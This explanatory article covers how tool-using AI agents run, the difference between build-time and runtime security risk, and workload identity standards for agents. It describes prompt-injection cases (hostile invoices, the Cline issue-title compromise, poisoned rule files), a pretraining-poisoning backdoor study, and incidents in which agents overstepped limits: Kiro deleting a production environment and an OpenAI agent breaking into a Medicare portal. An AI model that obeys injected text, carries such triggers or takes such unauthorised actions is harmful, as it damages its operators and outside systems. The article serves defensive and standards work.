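# AI Agents at Runtime: Identity, Delegated Authority and Prompt Injection

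## What an AI agent is and what it needs in order to act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, in repeated steps, towards a goal. The model is the same kind used in chatbots, which takes in text and produces text. On its own it can draft a letter to a supplier, but in an agent it can also look up the supplier's address and send the letter, because the surrounding software turns some of its output into operations on other systems. A request for such an operation is a tool call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) include both reading and writing in their review of the security literature, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, so opening a file and making a payment are both tool calls.

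An agent acts in systems that belong to somebody, which raises two old problems of computer security. A service has to know which program is calling it and what that program may do. Both problems are fairly tractable with ordinary software, because its programmers decide in advance which operations it can perform. An agent chooses its operations as it runs, partly on the basis of text it has just read. The writer of that text may have no authority over the agent, which makes possible prompt injection, where an outsider plants instructions in what the agent reads. It is unsettled how far the existing standards for identity and permission apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts most of the difficult points to industry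 and researchers as open questions.

### The accounts assistant

Suppose a company gives its accounts department an agent. This accounts assistant works for Dana, an employee who pays the company's suppliers, and it has three tools.

| Tool | What it can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | Messages and attachments in the folder of Dana's mailbox that holds supplier email | Nothing |
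| `look_up_supplier` | The company's record of a supplier: name, contact, bank account, payment terms | Nothing |
| `schedule_payment` | The confirmation or error message that the payment service returns | Creates a payment from the company's bank account, given a recipient's account number, an amount and a date |

The bank sends a scheduled payment on the date given unless someone cancels it. The assistant has no tool for sending email or editing a supplier's record.

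An agent's tools determine what Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, calls its action space, the set of actions it can take in the world. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user switches on a dedicated Drive tool, provides a browser tool and the Google login, or lets it run code and supplies an access token. In the last two cases, the agent needs a credential as well as a tool. A credential is anything a program presents to gain access, such as a password, key, certificate or token. The accounts assistant needs one for the mail server, one for the supplier database and one for the payment service, or a single credential that all three accept.

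### One cycle of the agent

Dana asks the accounts assistant to pay the supplier invoices that fall due this week. Before the model receives her request, the software around it assembles a longer text, called the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and calls the surrounding software the harness. The accounts assistant's prompt would contain the company's standing instructions (for example, that the assistant handles only supplier payments), then the name, purpose and arguments of each tool, then Dana's request. Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. OpenAI's roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The assistant role marks the model's own earlier replies.

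The model then generates its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The output either is a message for Dana, which ends the cycle, or contains a tool call. In this case, it contains a call to `read_email`, with an argument that limits the search to recent messages. Nothing has happened in the mailbox yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

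The harness runs the tool by taking its name and arguments from the model's output, contacting the mail server, presenting the credential and collecting the messages. In Anthropic's design, the model receives only the tool's definition and result, not the code that runs in between, so the credential can stay in the harness. Keeping it there prevents the model from leaking the credential but does not limit which operations the model can request under it.

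The harness appends the messages to the prompt and queries the model again. One of them is an invoice from a paper merchant, so the model requests `look_up_supplier`, and the harness returns the merchant's record with its bank account. On the third pass, the model requests `schedule_payment` with that account number, the amount on the invoice and Friday's date. The payment service confirms, the harness appends the confirmation, and on the fourth pass the model writes to Dana that the payment will go out on Friday. The harness has queried the model four times and made three tool calls for this invoice, and Dana has seen one message.

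Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers rather than in the deploying company's software, and may repeat the loop several times before replying. The company's software usually receives information about those calls only after they have finished.

Codex resends the whole conversation on each pass rather than relying on OpenAI's servers to store it, and every new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. All of it has to fit into the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as "all the text a language model can reference when generating a response". The response also counts toward the window, along with the tool definitions and every tool result. Anthropic's current models have room for a million tokens. Agents can still fill that, since a single user request may set off hundreds of tool calls, and accuracy falls as the window fills up.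 Codex therefore compacts conversations past a certain length by replacing the accumulated items with a shorter list that represents them.

The context window also combines Dana's request and the paper merchant's email into one sequence of tokens, where labels separate them. The labels vary by developer. Codex records tool output as its own type of item. In Anthropic's interface, tool output goes in a marked block inside a message with the user role, which is also the role used for Dana's request.

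### Whose action it is

Several parties contribute to the payment that goes out on Friday. Surapani and colleagues arrange them as a hierarchy of principals, meaning the people, organisations or programs whose authority an action rests on. The human user, Dana, is at the top. Her employer, the deploying organisation, is below her. It chose the model and the tools, wrote the standing instructions and issued the credentials. Dana and her employer can want different things. She may ask for a payment that company policy forbids, and the company may have connected a tool that she has no right to use.

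The agent comes next in the hierarchy, and it may delegate to sub-agents, which are further agents that each do part of the job and report back. The accounts assistant, for example, might hand them batches of invoices at the end of a busy month. A sub-agent can have its own instructions, memory and credentials, so the company has one more place to look when it wants to know who did what. At the bottom are the services that carry out the calls, which here are the mail server, the supplier database and the payment service. Surapani and colleagues point out that such a service is both something the agent needs permission to use and a source of text that it will read, as the mailbox is. The suppliers who wrote that text are outside the hierarchy and have no authority to direct the assistant, even if they are owed money.

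In a conventional application, the service checks the permissions of the person who has logged in, and that person has usually chosen the action too. With an agent, these roles are split. Dana made the request, the model chose the action, the harness held the credential, and the payment service carried out the payment. A valid credential shows the payment service that the request came through the harness, but gives very little evidence of whether Dana wanted this particular payment.

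### Authentication, authorisation and least privilege

Security engineers divide the problem into parts, and the words for them are easy to mix up.

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. When the accounts assistant contacts the payment service, the service checks the key the harness presents and concludes that the caller is the accounts assistant rather than another program on the company's network.

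Authorisation determines what that caller may do. NIST's glossary defines it as a right or permission to access a system resource. Once the supplier database has authenticated the assistant, it lets the assistant read the paper merchant's record but would reject a request to change the bank account in it. The assistant's proof of identity is equally valid for both requests, so a service that only authenticated its callers would have allowed the change.

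Least privilege is a rule about how much to authorise. NIST's glossary entry *least privilege* defines it as the principle that a system should restrict a user or program to the "minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". Dana's mailbox also holds letters about salaries and much private correspondence. The assistant needs none of these to pay suppliers, so the company gives it access only to the supplier folder.

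The rule gets harder to apply as the accounts assistant's job expands beyond a narrow task and a few tools. Someone has to set the permissions before the agent starts, but the agent works out the necessary steps only afterwards. If Dana next asks it to find out why a supplier says it was paid twice, the assistant may need bank statements or old correspondence that nobody thought to include. The company can either grant such access in advance or leave the assistant unable to finish. Booth and colleagues list among their open questions how to establish least privilege for an agent when its developers cannot fully predict the actions it will need.

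### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides a common format for connecting agents to other systems, so the company does not have to write separate code for its mail server, its database, its payment service and each system it adds. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and its announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, gave the work of building a custom connection for every data source as the reason. Anyone who wants to offer tools to agents runs an MCP server, a small program that gives access to a database, a mailbox or some other system. The agent's side runs a client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes two main steps. First, the client asks for a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a formal specification of its arguments, which the harness can place in the context window.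 Then, when the model picks a tool, the client sends the name and arguments, and the server performs the operation and returns the result. The list may change over time, and it may depend on the permissions the client presents, so that a caller with read-only access sees only the tools that read. MCP handles those permissions through OAuth, an established standard for issuing access tokens. The protocol requires every server to have access controls but does not supply the rules, so each server decides what a caller may do.

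Developers have quickly adopted the Model Context Protocol. When the project behind it released a new version of the specification in July, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In that version, the client and server no longer keep a session open. Each request is sent separately, so the server cannot rely on having recognised the caller in an earlier one.

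Many developers publish their MCP servers openly, so researchers can count the tools these servers offer to agents. Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The total in January 2025 was about 4,900. Stein sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Action tools make up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. Most of that rise came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

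The 65% figure describes what people equip their agents to do, not how often the agents do it, because it is based on downloads, which are installations. Stein had to count each download as a single use of every tool on the server, although an agent may well read a hundred files for each one it edits. Download figures were also available for only about a fifth of the servers. The total is a lower bound, because tools that companies build for their own use never reach a public repository.

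Agents are still more typically used for software development and other IT work than as accounts assistants. IT work, including software development, accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, while business management, finance and customer service together account for 18% of the tools and 5% of downloads. But tools that move money are spreading. Stein found that the number of public servers able to execute a payment rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

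## Where build-time risk ends and runtime risk begins

Before the accounts assistant handles its first invoice, a security engineer can review the harness's code, the list of tools, the permissions attached to each credential and the standing instructions. That review can't cover the emails that suppliers will send once the assistant is in use.

A risk belongs to build time if someone could find it by inspecting what exists before the agent starts a task. It belongs to runtime if it depends on content, context or access that appears only while the agent carries out the task.

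| Risk | How it could arise in the accounts assistant | What an inspection beforehand would find | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | `schedule_payment` accepts a negative amount | The missing check | Build time |
| Malicious dependency | The harness uses an outside software package that contains an attacker's code | The attacker's code | Build time |
| Over-broad permission | The mail credential opens Dana's whole mailbox | The permission, but not what the assistant will do with it | Build time |
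| Planted instruction file | Someone slips a line into the standing instructions before launch | The line | Build time |
| Poisoned training data | The model learned from planted web pages to answer a certain phrase with a harmful command | The pages in principle, often nothing in practice | Build time, with difficulty |
| Injected email | An invoice carries a hidden instruction to pay a different account | Nothing, since the email does not exist yet | Runtime |
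| Stolen token | An attacker copies the payment service's token and uses it | At most, that the token is easy to copy or slow to expire | Runtime |
| Mistaken action | The assistant pays a supplier twice because the invoice arrived twice | Nothing certain | Runtime |

The same technique can be a build-time risk or a runtime risk. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) analyses skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. A skill's author may write hostile instructions into its main file, where a reviewer can read them. A skill with no hostile instructions of its own may fetch a web page that contains them, and a reviewer of the skill would find nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, a tool description that changes after approval is a runtime risk, as is memory that an attacker poisons while the agent works.

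Some recent attacks on coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, would have been easier to find by inspection than others. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was available for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026 in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Comparing this malicious dependency with Anthropic's own release would have exposed it. A week earlier, the company Forever Security had reported a planted instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder that told a coding agent to install a known malicious package. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, David (2026) recounts that Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran but could not determine how the file got there. An inspector could have found the file, but few would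 have thought to look in Downloads.

Inspecting the project would not have helped against a third attack. *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the code repository contained nothing malicious. The researchers had put the harmful part in a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address system, and Claude Code fetched and ran it while trying to fix an error. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, the attacker then had access under the developer's own account, although the agent had only been following a documented setup step.

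The test also assumes that the code someone inspected is the code that runs. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports a flaw, Plugin4Shell, that broke this assumption in four major coding agents. Marketplaces tied each plugin to a reviewed version, but the agents never checked that the code they loaded matched it.

The best-known list of risks to agents sorts them by what goes wrong, not by whether they arise at build time or runtime. It comes from OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes rankings of software vulnerabilities, and covers ten risks for agentic applications. The first four are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and supply-chain vulnerabilities, and the last is rogue agents. Several of the ten span build time and runtime. Abuse of privilege, for example, covers leaked credentials that let an agent operate far beyond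 its intended scope, which involves both a permission someone granted earlier and someone's later use of it. Even the supply-chain entry extends to runtime, because an agent can connect to new tools and other agents as it works.

### Claude Code Security and the fall in security shares

The contrast between build time and runtime became prominent in 2026 partly because of the stock market. On 20 February Anthropic released a limited preview of Claude Code Security, which reads a company's source code, looks for vulnerabilities and proposes patches, each of which a developer must approve. Most older scanners compare code with a list of known flaws. The new tool traces how data moves through an application and tries to disprove its own findings before an analyst sees them, according to Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026). Anthropic's team had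 already used its Claude Opus 4.6 model to find over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software that years of expert review had missed.

Shares in security companies fell the same day, including companies that do not scan code. *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, an analysis by the market research firm Forrester, gives the price changes from that day's open to its close.

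| Company | Main business | Change on 20 February |
|---|---|---|
| JFrog | Managing and checking software components | −24.6% |
| GitLab | Platform for developing software | −8.7% |
| Okta | Identity and login | −8.3% |
| CrowdStrike | Detecting attacks on running machines | −7.3% |
| Cloudflare | Network services and security | −7.1% |
| Zscaler | Network security | −4.3% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Network security | −1.1% |

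Forrester considered the fall in JFrog's shares the clearest signal, because JFrog sells specialised controls on the software supply chain that AI agents now threaten. Forrester called the falls in the shares of identity and runtime-security firms "sentiment contagion", pointing out that CrowdStrike does not analyse code and Okta does not repair flaws in it.

The selling continued on Monday 23 February, when CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler each lost around 11%, according to *AI-Driven Code Analysis* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The shares rebounded over the following days. CSIS, which has no security product to sell, concluded that investors had conflated build-time code security with the whole industry. The rebound is weak evidence for that, since it shows only that investors changed their minds, but the technical argument is sound.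 Security failures often come from configuration, login processes, infrastructure and user behaviour, which a tool that reads source code cannot observe. In the first table above, Claude Code Security would help mainly with vulnerable code. It also faces risks at runtime, and CSIS warns that attackers may target such scanners with prompt injection because they read code from untrusted repositories.

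Many of those who stress the distinction sell runtime products. Wise wrote *Build Time vs. Runtime* for Zenity, which sells runtime protection for agents, and the article ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. It recommends security at both stages but describes the most damaging incidents as runtime ones. NHI Mgmt Group, which sells training in managing the identities of programs, responded to Claude Code Security by arguing that a scanner cannot show which credentials an agent used or which systems it reached. That response drew on a blog post by Entro Security, another vendor. Vendors of build-time tools have a commercial interest too. Snyk (2026), which sells code scanning, reported that half of developers had installed at least one MCP server and that one in seven of those had a security finding.

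The vendors' interest is a reason to look closely at their numbers, though it does not make the distinction wrong. As evidence of runtime risk, Wise cites a survey by Zenity and the Cloud Security Alliance in which 53% of 445 IT and security professionals said that agents in their organisation had exceeded their intended permissions. But unless an agent breaks through a control, it can exceed its intended permissions only if its actual permissions are wider, and a review before launch could have found that.

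### Injecting an agent while it writes software

Prompt injection is no longer only a runtime risk when the injected agent helps build software. Some people call this "build-time prompt injection". It happened at Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, and Cline's *Post-mortem* gives the sequence of events.

In December 2025 Cline set up an automatic process in which Claude read each new issue, a bug report or request that anyone can post on the project's public page. Claude could also run commands in this process, so an outsider could write instructions into an issue's title with a reasonable chance that Claude would carry them out. Claude had narrow permissions in the project and could not change the source code. However, the process shared a store of temporary files with the nightly job that published Cline's software. An attacker who controlled the issue-reading process could tamper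 with files that the nightly job would load, and that job held the publishing credentials.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing about it until Khan made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the process within half an hour but cancelled the wrong token. On 17 February someone used the still-valid token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline replaced it about eight hours later. By then it had been downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to a blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The title's "compromised" is a strong word, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline found no malicious code in the package.

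This was a runtime risk for the agent that read the issues, because the hostile title did not exist when Cline configured the agent. But it was a build-time risk for the people who installed Cline, who received a malicious dependency and could have found the added installation step by reading the package. Whether a risk is build-time or runtime therefore depends on the system and the task. "Build-time prompt injection" is an attack on one system at runtime that then becomes part of another system's build.

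An attacker can also target the code an agent writes. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) studies rule files, which contain coding conventions for an agent to follow. Developers often download these files from public collections. The attacker adds a passage to a harmless rule file and publishes it. When a task would normally call for a particular package, the agent imports the attacker's package instead, and the finished program contains it. A developer could find the passage by reading the file, although the attacker words it to look like an ordinary convention.

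Finding such text at build time doesn't tell the developer how likely it is to work, because much of the danger depends on what somebody later asks the agent to do. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents on repositories containing planted instructions and found that the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, varied by a factor of up to 4.5 depending on the user's task. Requests to run a project's tests were especially dangerous. The agents treated the planted files as part of the test setup, so they often followed the instructions in them and seldom raised an alert.

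### Backdoors from training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. It exists before the agent starts any task, which should make it a build-time risk, but an inspector may have no realistic way to find it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether an outsider could plant a backdoor in a model just by putting documents on the web. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which came from planted documents. The most effective of these looked like ordinary technical notes and presented a certain command as the routine response to a certain situation. The command would download and run a script from the attacker's server. The researchers then trained each model to work as a command-line agent, using only clean data.

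The backdoor survived. In one version the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily turn up in an honest user's request. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of the test requests containing such a path, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion, for 13.1%. A request counted as a success for the attacker if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, so these figures overstate the risk of any single attempt. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The largest model's figure fell to 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters placed in material attached to an unrelated task.

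A standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger did not expose the poisoned models, which never produced the command and were about as capable as models trained on clean text. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later fine-tuning could erase an agent's backdoor, leave part of it, leave it intact or reroute it.

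Someone who read all the training text could find the planted documents, but nobody can read 100 billion tokens, and a company that buys access to a model usually cannot see its training text at all. The test should therefore be whether an inspector could find the documents with the access and time they really have. By that standard, a backdoor may be a build-time risk for the model's developer and a runtime risk for the company that deploys it. Hu and colleagues similarly consider monitoring an agent's actions before they run a more practical defence than cleaning the data, because the agent still has to issue the command, whatever the trigger is.

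It is uncertain how far the result extends to commercial models. Hu and colleagues expect these models to be at least as vulnerable, because they are far larger than 4 billion parameters and success rose with model size in every configuration, but the researchers have not tested this. Their backdoor also always produced the same fixed command.

### Harm without an attacker

Runtime risk exists even when no one is hostile. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The *Financial Times* reported this, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives both that account and Amazon's response. According to the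 newspaper, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and the engineers had not needed a second person's approval.

Amazon rejected the story's emphasis and attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon also described the event as very limited. The interruption affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

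Forrester found the explanation unconvincing. In its view, the broad permissions would have done no harm if the agent had not chosen a course that "no reasonable human developer" would take. That claim goes further than the public evidence, since Amazon has not published its internal review and people do delete production systems by mistake. Still, the two accounts are compatible. An inspection in November could have found the excessive permission but not the decision to delete the environment, which the agent made while working on a particular problem. Amazon now requires peer review for access to production systems, which addresses both problems because a second person considers the access before any person or agent uses it.

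The other case went beyond the owner's systems. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked its public models' usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents laid before parliament. The agent got the server to run commands without an account or password, read some of the server's internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called it the first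 known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Nobody outside OpenAI had directed the agent to do any of this, and its task was harmless. Before the task began, the portal already had a flaw that its owner could have found, and OpenAI had left the agent a route to the open internet. But the agent's decision to attack a government server to answer a question about spending arose during the task.

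The incident also shows that runtime can start earlier than people assume. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in "internal training and evaluation", which most companies would think of as preparation. An agent with live access to other people's systems is already at runtime, even if its release is months away. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and now serves web pages from stored copies. OpenAI has also increased its monitoring.

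### The case that build time decides everything

OpenAI's first remedy, removing the route to the internet, supports Hill's argument in *Build-time is where agent security is won or lost* that people settle an agent's security before it runs. The runtime vendors take the opposite view. Hill's example is a coding agent that deleted a production database in 2025. Somebody had decided in advance on the agent's network route to the database, its credential that could delete tables, and the harness that let the command through.

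Training and prompting help only if the model behaves as intended. Hill prefers limits that hold even if the model is confused or an attacker has hijacked it. Examples are giving the agent few tools and short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, and keeping test systems truly separate from live ones. The harness should also block every destructive action, such as deleting files or changing payments, unless someone has authorised it for that run. Hill adds that an agent with fewer tools also works better, because the model has fewer descriptions to read and chooses tools more accurately.

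How much damage an agent could possibly do is largely fixed at build time. Narrower permissions would probably have prevented the Kiro outage, and an agent with no live internet connection could not have reached the Medicare portal. Even runtime policy checks, which allow or block each action as the agent attempts it, depend on rules that somebody wrote earlier.

It is less convincing about actions the agent needs to take. Suppose the company follows Hill's advice with the accounts assistant. It keeps the three tools and the limit to supplier email, and makes `schedule_payment` refuse any bank account that is not in the supplier database. A hidden instruction in an invoice can no longer send money to a stranger. It might still cause the assistant to pay a real supplier ten times what the company owes, and no permission distinguishes that payment from a correct one, because the difference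 lies in an invoice that arrived this morning. Hill's answer is to hold payments until a person approves them. The company can make Dana the approver at build time, but Dana still has to check at runtime whether each amount is right.

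## How a running agent proves which program it is

The payment service can set tighter limits on the accounts assistant than on Dana only if it can tell them apart. Often it can't, because the quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an existing credential. Dana might give the assistant her login, or a developer might paste an API key (a fixed string that a service accepts from anyone who presents it) into the assistant's configuration file. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, describes both practices as old mistakes that companies are repeating as they rush to deploy agents.

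### Borrowed logins and shared keys

If the assistant logs in as Dana, the payment service records every payment as hers. If a supplier is paid twice, nobody can tell from the record whether Dana or the assistant scheduled the second payment. Finance and health care depend on non-repudiation, meaning that whoever carried out a transaction can't plausibly deny it later, but Dana can plausibly deny any payment made through a shared login. The company also can't block the assistant's access without blocking Dana's. As long as the login works, the assistant can do anything Dana can, including reading the letters about salaries.

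Much the same happens when an agent runs on an employee's own computer under the employee's account, which is how many developers prefer to work. The agent's commands run with the employee's authority. NIST adds that running agents this way makes them hard to list in a central register and encourages people to leave credentials in local files.

An API key at least distinguishes the assistant from Dana. But it doesn't prove who is calling, since any person or program with a copy can use it, and it usually gives access to everything the service offers. Copies turn up unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. If three programs share one key, the company can't cancel it for the assistant without breaking the other two, which gives it a reason to delay. A stolen copy works until somebody replaces the key, and people make mistakes doing that, as when Cline cancelled the wrong token.

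### Identity from the platform

Companies with large computer systems had this problem long before AI agents. Hundreds of programs may call one another, and many run for only a few minutes. Giving each program a password doesn't solve the problem, because a program that fetches its password from a secure store needs another password to open the store.

A workload identity is a cryptographic identity issued to a running program (a workload) rather than to a person. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is a widely used program that implements it. SPIRE assigns an identity based on what the surrounding platform can detect about the program, so the program doesn't need a secret to obtain one.

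The accounts assistant's SPIFFE identifier might be:

`spiffe://company.example/finance/accounts-assistant`

The first part, `company.example`, is the trust domain, the set of systems that rely on the same issuing authority. The company chooses the rest of the identifier. The identifier isn't secret and proves nothing by itself, since any program could send it. The assistant obtains proof in five steps.

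1. An administrator registers the identifier with the SPIRE server, along with the properties a program must have to receive it. For the assistant, these might be a particular software image, a particular service account and a machine in the finance department's cluster.
2. A small SPIRE helper program runs on each machine. It proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed. (SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", but it contains no language model.)
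3. The assistant's harness starts and asks the helper for an identity, without presenting a password. The helper asks the operating system and the platform which program is at the other end of the connection, and compares the answer with the registered properties. This check is attestation.
4. If the properties match, the server signs a certificate that contains the identifier, a public key and an expiry time, by default an hour away. The harness receives the certificate and the matching private key. The helper renews both before they expire.
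5. The harness connects to the payment service, and each side presents its certificate. The payment service checks that the trust domain's authority signed the harness's certificate and that it has not expired. The harness also signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, which shows that it holds the key and hasn't merely copied the certificate. Only then does the service read the identifier and look up what the accounts assistant may do.

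The exchange in the last step is mutual TLS, which encrypts traffic as secure websites do but requires both sides to prove who they are. The private key never crosses the network, so an attacker who reads a log or intercepts the traffic gets nothing usable. The company can shut out the assistant by deleting its registration, which doesn't affect Dana's login. The assistant's last certificate then expires within the hour.

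An attacker who takes over the machine is harder to stop, because they can use the key without copying it. Storing the key in dedicated hardware makes it harder to copy but doesn't stop the attacker from using it on that machine.

Mutual TLS also has trouble with the gateways that many companies put in front of their services. These gateways end the encrypted connection and open a new one, so the payment service receives the gateway's certificate instead of the harness's. In that case, the harness can send its request with a signed token containing its identifier and public key, and a proof signed with the private key. SPIFFE's older token type, the JWT-SVID, isn't tied to a key, so anyone who copies one can use it until it expires. The main protection is its short lifetime.

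### The IETF draft

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) apply this machinery to AI agents. They submitted the draft, dated 6 July, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The six work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, and several of those companies sell identity or security products. They propose no new protocol. They think too many groups are reinventing existing mechanisms, which will produce systems that can't work together.

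The central claim is that an agent is a workload. Like any other workload, it should have exactly one identifier and a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The credential must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents. If an older service accepts only its own kind of credential, the agent can still use its workload credential by exchanging it for one made for that service.

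They also forbid the language model any access to the credentials, a rule that the accounts assistant already meets because its harness holds them.

Under the draft, the issuer should assess the agent's condition as well as identify the program before issuing or renewing a credential. This assessment can include whether the agent's software is intact, where the software came from, how it is configured and where it is running. A riskier agent may need several independent signals. If someone replaces the harness's code between renewals, the issuer can refuse the next certificate, provided that it measures the code again. The draft doesn't prescribe any particular measurement, so two companies could both follow it and have very different grounds for trusting their agents.

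The draft is part of a wider effort by the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). Kasselman said in April 2025 that the IETF had chartered the group a year earlier. WIMSE generalises the SPIFFE model, and a SPIFFE identifier counts as a WIMSE identifier. The group is writing separate specifications for the identifier, the certificate and token formats, the proof that a caller holds its key, and signatures on individual web requests. Under a recent change to the signature specification, the service copies a one-time value from the request into its signed response, so an attacker can't pass off the response to another request as the response to this one.

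None of these was finished when the group met in July 2026. According to the IETF minutes, most were at or near the last round of review within the group, and several editors hoped to finish before the November meeting. The group has since adopted the agent draft. By 9 September, the group's own version, named for the "agent identity management system" it describes, had replaced Kasselman and colleagues' text. Adoption commits the group to working on the subject but doesn't make the text a standard.

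### What the identity should name

Some participants at the July meeting questioned treating agents as workloads. One opposed adopting the draft at that stage because it conflated definitions, and another asked whether the group could keep "agent" and "workload" apart. A third doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether a program with only a client name and a password would count as one. Many agents now in use fit that description, and calling them workloads doesn't give them a platform that can confirm their identity.

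Even when an agent is plainly a workload, it is unclear what the identifier should refer to. Suppose the company runs four copies of the accounts assistant at the end of the month.

| What the identity names | Possible ending of the identifier | When it changes | What the company can shut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software | `/accounts-assistant` | When the company replaces the program | All four copies together |
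| The running instance | `/accounts-assistant/copy-3` | Each time a copy starts | One copy |
| The task | `/accounts-assistant/invoices-week-49` | With each request from Dana | One job |

Naming the software is simplest for the payment service, which then needs only one rule for the accounts assistant. But if a hostile email hijacks the third copy, the service can't use that name to block only that copy. Naming each copy fixes this, but the service will then keep receiving requests from callers it has never seen before. Kasselman and colleagues require one identifier per agent, which leaves open whether four copies count as one agent or four.

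The question came up again in November, at a joint session of the WIMSE and OAuth working groups. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports from that session that the field has not always clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it.

Two proposals try to have both. *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens* (McGuinness, 2026) has the instance present its own identity in a signed token to the server that issues access tokens. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele and colleagues, 2026) addresses platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives every agent a meaningless string as its identifier and never reassigns it, so a new agent can't inherit access meant for an old one. An outside service decides once to trust the platform and then doesn't reject an agent merely for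 being new, though its own policy still determines what the agent may do.

A separate identity for each task would give the finest control, but I find it hard to see what it adds beyond a permission that expires when the task ends. The IETF draft places *agent mission* under authorisation rather than identity, which seems right.

Sub-agents make the choice more urgent because, in many systems, they use the credentials of the agent that started them, so their requests appear to come from the parent. A proposal called PEDIGREE, presented at the July meeting, would add a record of each handover on top of the workload credentials. Some attendees were not sure a new mechanism was necessary. One asked how agents could share a credential at all if using it requires a private key, and another pointed out that OAuth already has ways to prevent such sharing.

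Those objections hold when the sub-agent is a separate program on a separate machine. Often, though, it is only another prompt that the same harness sends to the model. The harness signs for both parent and sub-agent with one key, and SPIRE can't distinguish them because both run in a single operating system process. A company that wants its sub-agents to have separate identities has to run them as separate programs or trust the harness to label its requests accurately.

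Another question is whether an agent's identity should include its model version and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives. The accounts assistant would behave differently with another model, even if nobody changed the harness. In a comment to NIST, Thornton (2026), who founded a small company that builds identity and monitoring tools for agents, proposed a three-layer identity whose first layer is the agent's software and version. The IETF draft treats the language model as external to the agent that calls it, and allows a credential to carry extra attributes but doesn't require any.

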